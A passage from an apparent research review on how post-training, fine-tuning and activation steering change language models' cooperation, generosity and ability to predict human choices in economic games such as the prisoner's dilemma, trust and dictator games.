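| Average | 58 | 38 | 37 |

Contributions rose from the base model to the last checkpoint in four of the seven lineages. The average still fell, because the other three base models contributed almost every time and so had more room to fall.

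Those three base models were probably not cooperating in any meaningful sense. SmolLM2's base model chose the cooperative move at least 99 per cent of the time in five games, whatever the payoffs. Yet in the traveller's dilemma, where both players do well if both claim a lot, its average claim was close to the minimum. A model that always picked the first option would play like this if the prompts listed the cooperative move first in the other games and the lowest claim first in this one. It would also ignore the history. Post-training may therefore have produced part of the "amplification" just by teaching some models to respond to the prompt.

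The base models of OLMo and Nemotron give better evidence because their choices varied with the payoffs. As the cost of volunteering rose from an eighth to seven eighths of the benefit, the volunteering rate fell from 83 to 30 per cent for OLMo's base model and from 98 to 82 per cent for Nemotron's. Post-training made cooperation fall more in both lineages when the prompt showed a longer history, as expected from Liu and colleagues' conclusion, but two lineages are a small sample.

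*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) also found more cooperation before post-training. It measured which move Llama 3 8B favoured at each layer during a prisoner's dilemma. In the base model, the tendency to cooperate reached about 0.99 in the late layers and stayed high. In the post-trained version, the last layer shifted the choice towards defection. The study concludes that post-training restrains an existing tendency to cooperate. This agrees with the Llama result in the table above, but the two base models are closely related, and a habit of picking one option could again look like cooperation.

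### Opposite effects within one lineage

The same training can raise cooperation in one game and lower it in another. Zephyr's last checkpoint contributed 41 percentage points more often than its base model in the public goods game but gave 33 percentage points less often in the donation game. In both games, players give up some of their own payoff to benefit others, so much of this difference probably comes from how the prompts describe the games. Testing only one of them would have led to the wrong conclusion about the general effect of Zephyr's training.

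Different kinds of reward training can also have opposite effects. Liu and colleagues tested Nemotron at seven checkpoints. The table gives its average cooperation at each checkpoint across five games, with forty rounds visible.

| Latest training | Cooperation |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46% |
| Demonstrations | 45% |
| Human preferences | 39% |
| Following explicit instructions | 53% |
| Mathematics | 54% |
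| Programming | 53% |
| Software repair | 52% |

Training on human preferences lowered cooperation, and the next stage raised it by more than it had fallen. When Liu and colleagues added the trust game to the average, the final checkpoint and the base model both cooperated 54 per cent of the time. But the final checkpoint's cooperation rate fell 10 points when the prompt showed forty rounds instead of two, while the base model's fell 6.

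The estimated effect of post-training can depend on whether a game is played once or repeatedly. In a single volunteer's dilemma, checkpoints trained on preferences or rewards volunteered 2.7 points more often than those trained only on demonstrations, but in repeated play they volunteered 7.3 points less often. From single to repeated play, the difference shifted toward less volunteering in all seven lineages.

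### Predicting people's choices

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* tested whether base or post-trained models better predict what people do. It compared 120 base models with post-trained versions from the same developers on 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of repeated game: bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation, and simple two-move games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Each prompt described the rules and the person's role, then gave the history up to one of the person's decisions. The score was the correlation between the probability the model gave an option and whether the person chose it.

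The base model scored higher than its post-trained version in 213 of 235 valid comparisons, and its advantage remained when both received the same prompt format. The reported p-value, below 10⁻⁴⁰, was calculated as if the comparisons were independent, although 97 of them involve Qwen models. But base models also scored higher in most comparisons within each of the seven largest model families, so the result doesn't depend on Qwen.

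In one-shot games, the post-trained version was the better predictor in 57 of 71 pairs. The same reversal appeared within the bargaining games, where post-trained models were the better predictors in 61 of 93 comparisons in the first round but only 4 of 86 in later rounds. The researchers suggest that post-training moves a model towards behaviour that people endorse and away from the bluffing and retaliation that develop over repeated play.

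These results don't show which version cooperates more, because correlation doesn't depend on the average level. Suppose people cooperate 80 per cent of the time after a partner cooperates and 20 per cent after a defection. A model that gives 95 and 35 per cent scores as well as one that gives the exact rates, although both its rates are 15 points too high. A model that gives 50 per cent in both cases gets no credit, even if its average matches people's. The test also uses histories from human play, which the model might never reach in its own games.

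In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) scored models by the probability each gave to each human response, a measure that does penalise a wrong average. Their data cover about 26 million responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments. Post-training made predictions worse in all three model families they tested. The effect was small but grew across generations, from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. It isn't inevitable, because a model that they had trained further on people's responses made better predictions, even in experiments that its training hadn't covered.

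### Training GPT-4o to be selfish or Kantian

Developers can also try to give a model specific preferences. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, started from GPT-4o, which cooperated 97 per cent of the time when moving first in a sequential prisoner's dilemma. People did so 30 per cent of the time. The researchers trained one copy to maximise its own payoff and another to follow a partly Kantian utility function:

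*U* = (1 − κ) × (own payoff, given what the player expects the other to do) + κ × (own payoff if the other followed the same strategy)

The Kantian copy's target was κ = 0.5. Each copy learned from 400 worked solutions to sequential prisoner's dilemmas. Lu and colleagues then had both copies play a sequential prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and an ultimatum game, and fitted a utility function that combines κ with the Fehr–Schmidt α and β. The table gives their estimates, with each trained copy's target in brackets. Choice precision is the inverse of the noise parameter they report.

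| Parameter | People | GPT-4o | Selfish copy | Kantian copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α (dislike of being behind) | 0.16 | 0.04 | −0.03 (0) | −0.01 (0) |
| β (dislike of being ahead) | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.22 (0) | 0.44 (0) |
| κ (Kantian weight) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 (0) | 0.41 (0.5) |
| Choice precision | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.41 |

After training, the selfish copy of GPT-4o never cooperated as the second mover, whereas the original model had nearly always cooperated after a cooperative first move. Describing the same preferences in a prompt, without training, left cooperation high.

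But neither copy acquired exactly the intended preferences. The selfish copy's κ moved away from its target, and the copy always cooperated as the first mover. It did so even in a game where, by its own stated expectations, cooperating would earn 27.5 points on average and defecting about 50. It also refused every offer of 15 points in an ultimatum game where refusing earned only 10. Lu and colleagues suggest that the training examples included too many games in which cooperating first earns more. If so, the copy may have partly learned a typical answer, "cooperate first, defect second", instead of the calculation behind it. Fine-tuning can be more exact. Buchanan and Foster, for example, trained a model to a chosen level of risk aversion.

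Lu and colleagues exposed the failures by testing games that were not in the training data and comparing the copy's moves with its stated beliefs. Without these checks, the fitted β of 0.22 would suggest that the copy was about as averse to being ahead as people are, although its training had not aimed for any such aversion.

### Steering generosity inside Llama

Researchers can change how much a model gives without retraining it. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B two dictator-game prompts that were identical except for the word "generous" or "selfish". The model gave away 49 per cent of the money with "generous" and 22 per cent with "selfish", compared with 46 per cent when the prompt contained neither word.

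To find what differed inside the model, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity down into many separate features. They selected 2,048 features that differed consistently between generous and selfish prompts across nine pairs of wordings. From 655 of these they built a steering vector **f** for each layer, which points from the "selfish" activity towards the "generous" activity. While the model answers an ordinary prompt, they add a multiple of this vector to its internal state **h**:

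**h**′ = **h** + *c***f**

In a trust game, the model normally invested 16.4 per cent of its money, compared with 43.2 per cent when *c* = 1 and 2.8 per cent when *c* = −1. The same vector, built entirely from the dictator game, raised or lowered contributions to a public good and offers in the ultimatum game. It barely changed answers to three numerical puzzles, so it doesn't simply make the model choose larger numbers.

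The "altruism" vector may strengthen a preference for equal division rather than altruism. That would explain why positive steering led the model to give more and also raised the smallest offer it would accept in the ultimatum game. A more altruistic responder should accept smaller offers, because refusing takes money away from the proposer. In Fehr–Schmidt terms, the vector seems to raise both α and β.

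The experiment can't show whether pretraining or post-training produced these features, because Zhang and colleagues examined only the post-trained model. A natural next step would be to apply the same steering vector to the base version of Llama. If the vector also changed giving in the base model, post-training would at most have altered how strongly the model uses features that pretraining had created.

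### Does alignment training make models cooperative?

The general claim that training on human preferences makes models more cooperative is not well supported. In CoopShift's repeated games, the checkpoints trained on preferences or rewards cooperated less on average than the base models. But that average can't establish that such training reduces cooperation, because it depends heavily on three base models whose choices may not have depended on the game. Nemotron became less cooperative with preference training, while Zephyr became far more cooperative in one game and less cooperative in another.

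The one-shot predictions also fit the claim poorly. Across 76 pairs of models, predictions from post-trained versions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the game-theoretic equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for base versions. The equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma is to defect, whereas training that only favoured approved behaviour should have moved predictions towards cooperation. The post-trained models may therefore have learned the textbook analysis as well as what people approve of.

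Results from reasoning models suggest that some kinds of training can remove cooperation. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o cooperated in 95 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in 16 per cent. Lu and colleagues found almost no cooperation from the later reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini. These models may differ in much more than whether they were rewarded for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems, so the results don't establish that such rewards make a model calculate its own payoff and defect. Nemotron's cooperation hardly changed when it went through the same kinds of training.

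The claim could still be true of particular commercial models. GPT-4o's generosity, or Claude's cooperation in last rounds, might well come from post-training. The developers could test this by running the same games on their unreleased checkpoints, with scripted partners and the order of the options counterbalanced. Outside researchers can't, because they have no access to the base versions.
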